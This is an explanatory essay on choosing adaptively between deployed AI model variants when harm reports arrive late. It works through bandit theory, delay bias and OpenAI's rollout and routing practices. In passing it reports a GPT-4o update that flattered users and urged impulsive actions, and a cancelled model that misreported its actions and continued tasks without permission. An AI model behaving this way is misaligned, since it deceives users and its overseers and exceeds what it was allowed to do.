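# Late harm reports and the adaptive choice between deployed AI model variants: when randomised exposure keeps the choice consistent

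## What does it mean to choose between model variants adaptively and consistently?

A company that runs a public AI model can serve several versions at once, sending some conversations to each, and compare the results. If the split of traffic stays fixed until the comparison ends, this is an ordinary experiment. The choice becomes adaptive when the company shifts traffic during the comparison towards the version that has done best so far. Fewer people then get the worse version while the evidence comes in, but the company may be acting on badly incomplete evidence, especially about harm. Someone who follows dangerous medical advice from a chatbot may complain weeks later or never, and in the meantime the company has assigned many more conversations.

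Statisticians call decisions of this kind multi-armed bandit problems. They have proved that a partly random assignment rule can settle on the right choice in the long run, and under certain conditions even when outcomes arrive late. Their examples involve patients, advertisements and news articles. No published work appears to apply these theorems to harm reports about AI models, so the application to model variants, including all the arithmetic about variants A and B below, is derived from the published definitions.

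### The bandit problem

The name "multi-armed bandit" comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay out differently. In the basic version described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), an algorithm has a fixed number of "arms". In each round it picks one arm and collects a reward drawn at random from that arm's fixed distribution. The original application was medical trials, where each arm is a treatment and each round is a patient. The designer of a trial wants useful data and as little harm to the patients as possible.

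When a company has several versions of a model, each version is an arm or, more plainly, a variant. Each interaction with a user is a round, and the selector is the rule that uses the evidence received so far to assign the interaction to a variant. The reward is 1 if the interaction causes no harm and 0 if it does, so a variant's mean reward is its probability of causing no harm. A variant's gap is the highest mean reward among the variants minus its own.

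In the running example, variant A, the established one, harms 1 user in 1,000, and variant B, the new one, harms 2 in 1,000. Their mean rewards are 0.999 and 0.998, a gap of 0.001. The selector does not know these numbers at the start and has to estimate them. For simplicity, each user has one interaction.

The company often knows something about the user and the request before it assigns a variant, such as the language or whether the question concerns software or medication. This information is called the context, or covariate. Slivkins explains that an arm may be excellent in some contexts and terrible in others, so the algorithm's goal becomes learning a policy that maps contexts to arms. B might be safer for programming questions but more dangerous for questions about drug doses. *Adaptive Algorithm for Multi-armed Bandit Problem with High-dimensional Covariates*, by Qian, Ing and Liu,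 therefore measures an algorithm against an "oracle" that always picks the best arm for each context. In the running example, A is better in every context and each variant's harm rate is the same across contexts, which keeps the calculations short.

The problem is hard because the selector receives only the outcome of the variant it used. An investor, by contrast, learns at the end of the day how every stock moved, including the ones they did not buy. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the example of a doctor, who observes how a patient responds to the treatment prescribed but never how the same patient would have responded to another. Similarly, if a user comes to harm after talking to B, nobody knows what A would have answered, or what the user would then have done. The selector therefore gains evidence about a variant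 only while it keeps using that variant.

A purely greedy selector, one that always uses the variant with the best record, can get stuck for this reason. In a small example from Foster and Rakhlin, arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, while arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, so arm 2 is better on average. The algorithm tries each arm once and is greedy from then on. With probability 1/4, the single try of arm 2 gives 0, and the algorithm uses arm 1 in every later round, losing an average of 1/4 per round.

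Rare harms produce the same trap more slowly. Suppose A's true harm rate is 1 in 1,000 and B's is 1 in 500. The selector gives each variant 300 trial interactions, learns every outcome immediately, and afterwards always chooses the variant with the lower observed harm rate. There is about a 14% chance that A shows at least one harm and B shows none, in which case the selector moves everyone to B. A's observed rate then stays at 1 in 300 or higher, because A gets no more users unless B's observed rate rises above it. In roughly three quarters of these runs, B's observed rate never rises that high, and the selector stays with the more harmful variant.

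*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) lists results in which greedy selection comes close to the best possible performance in some linear models with contexts, and proves further such results for problems with very many arms. A company with two or three variants cannot rely on either set of results, so it needs some way of going back to a variant that currently looks worse.

### One round of epsilon-greedy selection

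Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe the trade-off as a balance between staying with the option that gave the best results in the past and exploring options that might give better results in the future. The simplest way to strike this balance is the epsilon-greedy rule, which mostly uses the variant that looks best and occasionally uses another at random. Arya and Yang (2019), in *Randomized Allocation with Nonparametric Estimation for Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits with Delayed Rewards*, give the version that matters for late harm reports. It starts by using every variant in turn until at least one outcome has arrived for each, then follows the same procedure in every later round.

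At interaction 10,001 in the running example, a user arrives and the selector reads the context. It estimates each variant's mean reward in that context from the outcomes that have arrived so far. One method is to sort past interactions into cells of similar context and average each variant's rewards within the cell. Suppose the estimates are 0.9985 for A and 0.9990 for B, which wrongly favour B, since A is in fact safer. The selector then chooses at random, assigning A with probability π_n, the exploration probability at interaction n, and B otherwise. (With more than two variants, it assigns each variant that does not look best with probability π_n.) If π_n is 0.1, the user has a 10% chance of getting A. Any outcomes that arrive next may come from this interaction or from one three weeks old. The selector updates the estimates for the variants they concern, or leaves the estimates unchanged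 if nothing arrives, and repeats the process for the next user.

The exploration probability has to shrink, because if it stayed at 10%, a tenth of all users would keep getting the worse variant long after the question was settled. It must not shrink too fast either, since a selector that stops exploring early can get stuck on the worse variant, as the greedy one does. One of the schedules in Arya and Yang's simulations is π_n = n^(−1/4), the reciprocal of the fourth root of the interaction number n. That gives 10% at interaction 10,000, about 3% at one million and 1% at 100 million. The total is about 42,000 exploratory assignments in the first million interactions, or 4%, and about 1.3 million in the first 100 million, or 1.3%. The number of exploratory assignments grows without limit while their share falls towards zero, and the rule needs both properties. In the same simulations, which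 ran for 10,000 rounds with three arms, a schedule that shrinks more slowly, n^(−1/6), did worse, which Arya and Yang attribute to the amount of exploration.

### Strong consistency

To say that such a rule "ends up right", one needs a measure. Arya and Yang use a ratio. For each of the first n interactions, take the mean reward, in that user's context, of the variant the selector actually used, and add these up. Then add up the mean rewards of the best variant in each context. The ratio is

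R_n = (total mean reward of the variants used) / (total mean reward of the best variants)

and it can never exceed 1. Because both totals use mean rewards, luck in individual outcomes drops out: a user who got B and happened to come through unharmed still counts as 0.998. A selector is strongly consistent if R_n tends to 1 with probability 1 as n grows without limit. Yang and Zhu (2002), in *Randomized Allocation with nonparametric estimation for a multi-armed bandit problem with covariates*, proved this property for randomised selection with prompt outcomes, and Arya and Yang extended it to late ones, provided that enough outcomes do arrive in time.

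In the running example, if B has received a share q of the interactions so far, then R_n = 1 − q × 0.001/0.999. This ratio tends to 1 exactly when q tends to 0, so a strongly consistent selector is one that sends a vanishing share of users to B, the more harmful variant.

An equivalent definition uses regret, the reward lost by not always using the best variant. Qian and Yang (2016), in *Kernel Estimation and Model Combination in A Bandit Problem with Covariates*, add up the gaps of the variants used and call a selector strongly consistent if, with probability one, this sum grows more slowly than n, so that regret per interaction tends to zero. Their setting covers yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a reader clicks on an advertisement, so it also fits whether an interaction causes harm. The two definitions agree if the average best reward stays bounded and away from zero, and here it is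 always 0.999. In this example, each interaction that goes to B adds 0.001 to regret, so total regret is the expected number of extra harms. If B serves a million users, regret is 1,000, and about 1,000 more people are harmed than under A.

### Regret, deadlines and single users

Strong consistency is a statement about a limit, and it is weaker than it sounds.

Consistency does not imply low regret, because regret may grow without limit as long as it grows more slowly than n. On the n^(−1/4) schedule, even a selector that ranked A first from the beginning would send about 42,000 of the first million users to B, causing about 42 extra harms. Slivkins gives bounds on regret after a finite number of rounds, which grow roughly as n^(2/3) for epsilon-greedy selection and roughly as √n for methods that adapt their exploration to the results. These are worst-case bounds for any rewards between 0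 and 1, and they are of little help when harms are this rare. At one million interactions, n^(2/3) is 10,000 and √n is 1,000, before constants and logarithms make both larger, while giving B to every user would cause 1,000 extra harms.

Naming the best variant by a given date is a separate problem from consistent selection and has its own measure. In *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008), the algorithm tries arms for n rounds and then recommends one. Its score, called "simple regret", depends only on how far the recommended arm's mean reward falls below the best arm's. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) notes that a poor choice at an earlier step adds nothing to simple regret, whereas cumulative regret counts the whole history. In practice, the two aims favour different ways of assigning users. A company that must decide by the end of the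 quarter does well to split traffic evenly, which yields as much evidence on B as on A but exposes half the users to B throughout. A selector that is cutting down its use of B collects less and less evidence about B, and it continues to assign users without ever declaring a best variant.

Consistency guarantees nothing for a single user. Even the best variant, A, harms 1 person in 1,000, and the selector keeps assigning B to some users by design. Those users face twice the risk they would face with A, however late they arrive. A finite run of bad choices also has no effect on the limit. If a selector gives B to the first million users and A to everyone afterwards, its ratio still tends to 1, as the definition requires, despite the 1,000 extra harms. This is a serious limitation if the harms are deaths, and better estimates cannot remove it.

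### Why a ratio near 1 can go with twice the harm

The ratio itself also has a weakness when harms are rare. The table gives the expected harms per million interactions in the running example for different shares of traffic sent to B.

| Share of users who get B | Expected harms | Extra harms compared with A | R_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 1.0000 |
| 10% | 1,100 | 100 | 0.9999 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 500 | 0.9995 |
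| 100% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.9990 |

A selector that always uses B makes the worst available choice at every step, yet its ratio is 0.998/0.999, or about 0.999. Harm has doubled, but the ratio has fallen by only about a thousandth. If the variants had harmed 100 and 200 users in 1,000, the same doubling would have lowered the ratio to 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. When harms are rare, the ratio barely reflects the difference between the variants because almost all the interactions it counts are harmless.

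Medical statisticians have long known about this effect. Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, asked in the title of a 1958 paper whether to count the living or the dead, and observed that the two counts often give estimates of quite different magnitude (Huitfeldt 2022, *Mindel C. Sheps*). *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues 2023) shows the effect with data on blood-pressure treatment and strokes. Among patients at mild risk, about 15 in 1,000 had a stroke within five years without treatment. Treatment multiplied their risk of a stroke by 0.6, a large benefit, but multiplied their chance of staying free of stroke by only 1.01. Among patients at higher risk, 2 in 10 had a stroke without treatment. Treatment again multiplied the risk by 0.6, but it multiplied the chance of staying free of stroke by 1.10.

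R_n is based on the users who were not harmed. Sheps preferred this survivors' ratio for harmful exposures. Huitfeldt explains that if the exposure protects nobody, the ratio's distance from 1 is the share of people harmed among those who would otherwise have been fine. For B that distance is about 0.001, so on the same assumption B harms about 1 in 1,000 of the users whom A would have left unharmed. The information is all in the distance from 1, so a reader who takes 0.999 for a high score would miss it.

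The definition must therefore require a limit of exactly 1, which forces the share of users sent to B to fall to zero. A company that accepted 0.999 as close enough would have accepted sending everyone to B. A threshold of 0.9999 would still let a tenth of users go to B permanently, and any other fixed threshold below 1 would also allow some permanent share.

No company ever reaches the limit, though, and it cannot calculate R_n from its logs, because the formula contains the true mean rewards, which nobody knows. So the company should also count the harms and interactions for each variant and calculate the difference in harm rates. In the running example, those counts would show that one variant's harm rate is twice the other's, at 2 per 1,000 interactions against 1 per 1,000, provided that the harms had been reported by the time someone looked.

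## What evidence decides between variants today?

Companies that choose between model versions today mostly use evidence other than harm reports. They compare versions on live traffic in three ways. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users, compares their behaviour with that of users on the old version, and then decides whether to launch. In a staged rollout, the company has already decided to launch, and it extends the new version to one group of users after another so that it can stop if something goes wrong. A router picks a model for each request, and some routers keep learning from the results of earlier requests. Only a router that keeps learning is a selector in the sense used here. In an A/B test or a staged rollout, people read the evidence and change the traffic by hand.

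### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described the first practice in detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, went wrong. The post lists four kinds of check before a launch. Offline evaluations are sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. In-house experts also talk to the model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch, but at the time they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but more to track progress than to stop a release. Finally, it ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage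 patterns.

The April update combined several changes, including an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the primary signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged and no deployment evaluation measured. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and launched because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

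The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

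The good A/B result is less surprising given how OpenAI used thumbs ratings. They helped train the model and were also one of the measures used to judge it. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, so the test was a weaker check than it looked.

OpenAI describes a single launch decision, made by people rather than an adaptive algorithm. It gives no size or length for the A/B test, no difference in ratings between the two versions, and no count of people harmed. The complaints also came within days, so the episode is no evidence about how a selector behaves when reports come late. OpenAI's concerns included mental health and emotional over-reliance, and such harms could take much longer to surface, but the problem it described in its test was a lack of the right signals. Another month of thumbs ratings would only have measured more precisely how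 much people liked the model.

An adaptive selector given the same ratings could have done worse. Suppose that in the running example the selector's reward is a thumbs-up, which users give variant A in 5 of every 100 interactions and variant B in 6 of every 100. B gets the higher reward, although it harms twice as many people. A strongly consistent selector would send B a share of users approaching 100%, causing about 1,000 extra harms per million interactions. More random exploration would not prevent this, because the selector would already have accurate estimates of approval and would still have no estimates of harm.

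### Live evidence since then

After the rollback, OpenAI said it might block a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, give more weight to interactive testing and, in some cases, run an opt-in "alpha" phase to get users' feedback before launch. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction takes time to observe, and OpenAI did not say how long it would wait or which version people would use in the meantime.

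A few later decisions show what has counted as evidence. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had found an increase in content flags, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The update was meant to improve the length of responses. The notes do not give the size of the increase or the threshold that triggered the rollback. This safety signal came from live traffic, and it can arrive almost at once because a flag marks something in the conversation itself, whereas a harm report concerns what happened to the user afterwards. Whether flags can stand in for harm reports is a separate question.

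Staff can also supply live evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new failures seen during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed them. The company paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations and closer monitoring. Internal use exposes far fewer people than a public launch, but employees are unlikely to bring a model the same problems as someone at home asking about medication.

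In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Pearl (2026) writes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model had got worse: it was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it continued with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI seems to have applied its 2025 policy, which listed deception among the behaviours it would treat as a reason not to launch. But the decision came before any public release, so it was not based on harm reports from the public.

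Harms from models already in use can at least be reported. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* extends the company's assessment of catastrophic and systemic risks to models it has deployed, and Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that automated monitoring, employees or feedback from end users can flag an incident. A response team then assesses the cause and scope and takes steps to contain it. This procedure could work well for a single severe case, but comparing two variants requires counts of harms and interactions for each.

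Nearly all of this detail comes from one company. No laboratory, including OpenAI, appears to have published a rule for how many harm reports, or how large a difference in reported harm between two versions, would stop a rollout or shift traffic.

### Staged rollouts and the pace of updates

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations in an access programme, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and the staged release was meant to give businesses time to address theirs, according to Semafor in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI had already slowed the release in August, when internal evaluations could not rule out "critical"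 cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

A rollout like this can limit damage, but it compares variants poorly. The company chooses the first users for their characteristics, so any difference in harm between them and everyone else mixes the effect of the model with the effect of those characteristics. Organisations with security staff may report more problems than ordinary users, or suffer fewer. A stage that lasts a few days will also end before harm reports that take weeks arrive.

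The speed at which companies replace models makes that worse. In May 2025 OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch a year earlier, or roughly one every ten weeks. Updates have since become more frequent for the Instant models, the fast ones that free ChatGPT users get by default. OpenAI lists changes to them on 22 January, 10 February, 3 March, 16 March and 28 May 2026, and iClarified's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5 Instant for ChatGPT With Improved Accuracy and Memory Controls* (2026) reports a new default model on 5 May. These six changes took place over 18 weeks, on average about three and a half weeks apart and never more than 50 days apart. They varied in size, and the January one altered only the default personality. Still, if a harm report took two months, OpenAI would already have changed the version it concerned, except perhaps the last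 one listed.

### Routers that keep learning

The closest thing to a running selector in a mass-market product has been the router that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. It sent each request either to a fast model or to one that reasons for longer before answering. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the company continuously trained the router on signals including when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. None of the signals OpenAI named measures harm, though it may have used others. OpenAI also gave no exploration probability, so an outsider cannot tell whether the router assigned any requests at random.

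By October 2025 OpenAI was also using the router for safety. It sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models, and then began sending such conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead. Signs of distress were therefore part of the context used to choose a model, but nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that the router's reward included what happened to the person later.

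In December 2025 OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that an unnamed source blamed the router for a fall in daily active users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The router was also expensive because it had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and that of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. If the source is right, a fast measure of engagement helped OpenAI decide to withdraw the router from these users.

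Researchers have built routers as contextual bandits, with each language model as an arm. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lets users set the balance between quality and cost. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (Tsai and Tran, 2026) uses a neural network to predict how useful each model will be, and *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system meant for commercial use. *Learning to Route and Schedule LLMs from User Retrials* (Bae, Son and Lee, 2026) infers satisfaction from whether people ask again. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) supplements real feedback with predicted rewards for models the router did not use.

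| Router | What the reward measures | Exploration while serving users |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Answer quality minus cost, weighted by user preference | None; the top-ranked model always gets the request |
| Tsai and Tran | Answer quality, discounted by cost | A bonus for uncertain models, when a second prediction favours exploring |
| Bao and colleagues | Answer quality minus cost, delay in answering and technical failures | A bonus for uncertain models, or none if the operator freezes the router |
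| Bae and colleagues | Whether the user accepts the answer or retries | Partly random, with a forced share that shrinks over time |
| Sridhar and colleagues | Accuracy traded off against cost | Every model keeps a minimum probability |

None of these rewards includes harm, and the word "safe" in this literature does not always refer to avoiding harm. Tsai and Tran use "safe" for the choice of the model with the highest predicted usefulness. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning*, a 2026 paper, compares routers in a table whose "Safety" column covers guarantees of satisfaction as well as of safety. The paper's own guarantee is about user satisfaction.

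Retries are the most natural of these signals, and they arrive quickly. Bae and colleagues chose them because people seldom give ratings. But a user who believes a dangerous answer has no reason to ask again, so the router would count that answer as a success. The method is otherwise close to the randomised rule described earlier, and forces exploration with a probability proportional to t^(−1/2), where t is the round. With a proportionality constant of 1, this gives at most about 2,000 forced explorations in the first million rounds, against 42,000 on the n^(−1/4) schedule. Sridhar and colleagues instead assume a minimum probability for every model, and a selector whose minimum never shrinks cannot be strongly consistent.

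The experiments rarely involve late feedback, because they mostly replay benchmarks in which every model's score on every question is already known. In Sridhar and colleagues' algorithm, the router receives the chosen model's reward within the same round.

In one comparison, exploration brought little or no gain over always using the same model. On a benchmark of 8,400 queries, Bao and colleagues scored four routers that had learned from scratch, seeing only the result of the model they chose. The routers scored between 69.8 and 70.7, while sending every query to DeepSeek-chat scored 70.3. Their own router scored 72.1 after preliminary training on questions that all ten models had answered, but it did no further learning once in use, so even a prompt harm report could not change its choices.

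An operator could add harm to such a reward, since Bao and colleagues allow the quality score to come from user feedback or a custom check. The default weights would then matter a great deal. Their reward is

reward = quality − 0.4 × cost − 0.3 × latency − penalties

where quality, cost and latency (the time taken to answer) each lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that quality is simply the reward of the running example, which averages 0.999 for A and 0.998 for B. If the two are equally fast and reliable, B earns the higher reward as soon as its cost is lower by more than 0.0025, a quarter of one per cent of the maximum on the cost scale. A tiny saving would outweigh a doubling of harm, even with every harm reported at once. The operator would have to give harm a much larger weight or impose a separate limit on it.

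*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, a 2026 study of companies that host the same open model, goes further and keeps some arms away from users altogether. It replayed a stream of school mathematics questions across 11 providers, one of which performed disastrously. A bandit that took cost into account mostly avoided that provider, but partly because it also happened to be expensive. If it had been cheap, an optimistic learner would have sent it users' requests before detecting the failure. The study's system therefore tests an uncertified provider with its own questions before sending it any user traffic. This works for failures that a test question can expose, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems, which can be checked against known answers. It protects much less against advice that seems reasonable when the user reads it but hurts them three weeks later.

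## How does a late harm report mislead the selector?

On the day of the conversation, the company's log has the same entry for a user who will come to harm three weeks later as for one who will not: an interaction and no report. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) builds this ambiguity into a bandit model of online advertising. Each time the algorithm shows an advertisement, it is random whether the user will eventually buy and how long the purchase will take. Until a purchase is recorded, the algorithm cannot distinguish a user who will never buy from one who will buy later.

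The selector still needs a rule for interactions that have produced no report. It could leave them out and average only the outcomes that have arrived. *Bandits in Prod* (2026), on running bandits in live software, computes each arm's average this way, which makes sense if good and bad outcomes are both reported. But Vernade and colleagues point out that if only purchases are ever reported, the average stays at 1 for every arm. Likewise, if only harms are reported, every variant would appear to harm every user.

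A milder form of this error occurs in epidemiology. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* (Britton and Scalia Tomba, 2019) discusses estimating the fatality rate of Ebola only from patients who have already died or recovered. Death came after 9 days on average and recovery after 17, so in a growing outbreak deaths are overrepresented among the resolved cases. With a true fatality rate of 70% and cases doubling every 20 days, the estimate is about 5% too high.

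The other option is to count silence as a "no" until a report arrives. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes an advertising pipeline that labels every interaction negative at once and adds a second, positive copy if the customer later buys. Yasui and Fujita (2020) explain in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* that the training data then labels some customers who will buy later as non-buyers. A selector that counts silence as safe similarly records some harmful interactions as harmless because their reports have not yet arrived.

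### A new variant on steady traffic

A constructed example shows the size of the mistake. Variant A harms 1 user in 1,000 and variant B harms 2 in 1,000, as before. Every harmed user of either variant eventually reports, after an exponentially distributed delay that averages 4 weeks. A variant's observed rate is its reports so far divided by its interactions so far. The company has run A for years, so nearly all of A's harms have been reported and its observed rate is close to 1 per 1,000. The company launches B today on a steady 100,000 interactions a week. The figures below are expected values, and actual results would vary a little by chance.

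If an interaction took place a weeks ago and caused harm, the probability that the report has arrived is 1 − e^(−a/4). That is 22% after one week and 63% after four. After w weeks of steady traffic, B's interactions are spread evenly over all ages from 0 to w. The average of e^(−a/4) over those ages is (1 − e^(−w/4))/(w/4), which is the share of harms still unreported. Hence

reported share = 1 − (1 − e^(−w/4))/(w/4)

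At week 2, w/4 is 0.5 and e^(−0.5) is 0.607, so the unreported share is 0.393/0.5, or 79%. Only the other 21% of harms have been reported, so B's observed rate is about 0.43 per 1,000, while its true rate is 2 per 1,000.

| Weeks since B's launch | Harms caused by B | Reports received | B's observed rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 23 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 400 | 85 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 800 | 294 | 0.74 |
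| 8 | 1,600 | 908 | 1.14 |
| 12 | 2,400 | 1,640 | 1.37 |
| 26 | 5,200 | 4,401 | 1.69 |

B looks safer than A until about week 6.4, when half of B's harms have been reported. After six months, B's observed harm rate is still 15% too low.

The crossing point comes later when B is only slightly worse than A, because B looks safer until the reported share of its harms reaches A's true harm rate divided by B's. B would stop looking safer within a week if it were ten times as harmful as A, but only after about 44 weeks if it were 10% more harmful.

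Frequent updates can prevent the crossing. OpenAI changed its Instant models about every three and a half weeks between January and May 2026. With the delays assumed here, a variant of that age would have a reported share of one third. A new variant less than three times as harmful as a long-established one would therefore still look safer when it was replaced.

### How extra traffic keeps the observed rate low

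So far B's traffic has stayed constant, but an adaptive selector gives more users to the variant that looks better. Those new users enter the denominator at once, but any harm they suffer enters the numerator weeks later.

Suppose B's traffic has been growing at a continuous rate g per week, so that it multiplies by e^g each week. There are then fewer old interactions than recent ones, and the share of B's interactions that are a weeks old is proportional to e^(−ga). Weighting the unreported share e^(−a/4) by these proportions and adding up over all ages gives g/(0.25 + g). The rest have been reported:

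reported share = 0.25/(0.25 + g)

This level does not depend on the number of weeks since launch. The reported share starts below it, then settles there for as long as the growth continues. The level is one half when g is 0.25, or growth of about 28% a week. If traffic grows any faster, B keeps looking safer than A. If B's traffic doubles every week, g is 0.69, the reported share is 27%, and B's observed rate is 0.53 per 1,000.

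No variant can grow like this for long, because it runs out of users. If B started with 1% of traffic and doubled its share every week, it would have all the traffic after 6.6 weeks. But its record would then consist mostly of very recent interactions, so it would continue to look safer for nearly five more weeks.

The formula is standard in epidemiology, where deaths lag behind cases in a growing outbreak. Britton and Scalia Tomba write it as 1/(1 + rμ), where r is the growth rate and μ is the average delay, which is the same expression when μ is 4 weeks. For an Ebola outbreak that doubles every 20 days, with deaths 9 days after notification on average, they find that dividing deaths by cases understates the fatality rate by about 24%. Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tested the formula on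 the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong. Using only data up to 27 March, they estimated a fatality rate of 18.1% (95% confidence interval 10.5% to 28.1%), and the final figure was 17.2%. Their estimates from the first days were too high, but the test is still good evidence that the formula captures a real effect.

The threshold of 28% a week depends on the shape of the delay distribution as well as on its average. Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015), in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*, give a rule of thumb for a fixed delay: the estimated fatality rate is too low by a factor of 2 for every doubling of cases that fits into the delay. If every harm report took exactly four weeks, B would therefore look safer whenever its traffic doubled in less than four weeks, or grew by more than 19% a week. *Delay-Adjusted Age-Specific COVID-19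 Case Fatality Rates in a High Testing Setting* uses a more general formula, for gamma-distributed delays:

reported share = (1 + gTv²)^(−1/v²)

Here T is the average delay and v is its standard deviation divided by its average. Setting v to 1 gives the exponential case. With the same four-week average, the threshold is about 21% a week if v is 0.5 and about 155% a week if v is 2. The threshold is higher when v is 2 because many reports arrive quickly and a few arrive extremely late. A company that knew only the average delay could not work out how fast a rollout would have to be to hide a doubling of harm.

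### A sudden switch

The epsilon-greedy rule described earlier switches to B as soon as B looks better, instead of raising B's traffic gradually. Suppose the company has a million interactions a week, gives B 10% of them for a six-week trial, and then lets a selector with an exploration probability of 10% choose between the variants. At week 6, B's observed rate is 0.96, so the selector switches to B and gives it 90% of users.

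One week later, B's observed rate has fallen to 0.62, though B itself has not changed. The rate fell because the selector added 900,000 new interactions to the 600,000 from the trial, and users have so far reported few of the harms from the new ones. The selector would count this drop as strong evidence for its choice. B continues to look safer for about five and a half weeks after the switch. In that time, about 4,400 more people are harmed than if A had stayed the favourite. If the company had run the trial for one more week, B's observed rate would have been 1.06 and the selector would have kept A.

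In advertising, the same delay tends to correct itself because the late event is a good one. A new advertisement looks worse than it is while its purchases are still on the way. If the selector then shows it less, a larger share of its exposures become old enough for their purchases to have been recorded, and its observed purchase rate rises. When the late event is a harm, a new variant looks safer than it is, so the selector sends it more traffic. Harms from these new exposures have not yet been reported, which makes the variant look even safer. The bandit literature on late purchases therefore understates the problem of late harm, even where its mathematics applies.

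Online shops deal with both late purchases and late refunds. Recommender systems commonly steer traffic by the predicted rate of purchases, but customers may ask for refunds weeks later. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied data from the shopping app Taobao in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*. They note that a late purchase makes a recommendation look worse than it is, while a late refund makes it look better. Refunds are the closer parallel to harm reports, although a shop learns of every refund it pays, whereas some harms may never be reported.

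### Out-of-date, immature and diluted records

Late reports can distort the choice in three ways, and the company needs to know which one it faces because not all of them go away with time.

The selector's estimate may simply be out of date. If every outcome, harmful or harmless, reached the company exactly four weeks after the interaction, and the selector averaged only the outcomes it had, it would have no data on B for four weeks. After that, its estimate would be about right, at 2 per 1,000. The delay matters because the selector keeps choosing between variants in the meantime. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, analyse UCB, a standard algorithm that always uses the arm with the highest plausible reward. With a fixed delay of d rounds, UCB may go on using a bad arm for up to d rounds before any evidence against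 it arrives. In the worst case this happens with one arm after another, so the extra regret grows with the number of arms times d. An algorithm that rotates equally among all the arms still in contention waits out the delay only once.

Out-of-date estimates also miss real changes in risk. Goldwasser (2026), in *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters*, compared an external benchmark with estimates of the share of hospitalised COVID-19 patients who died. When this share rose early in the Delta wave of summer 2021, the usual ratios of deaths to admissions rose late. Goldwasser proves that even a ratio based on the correct delay distribution lags, because today's deaths reflect the risk at the time of earlier admissions. If B became more dangerous in June, perhaps because users had found a new way to misuse it, the reports arriving in June would still mostly reflect its risk in May.

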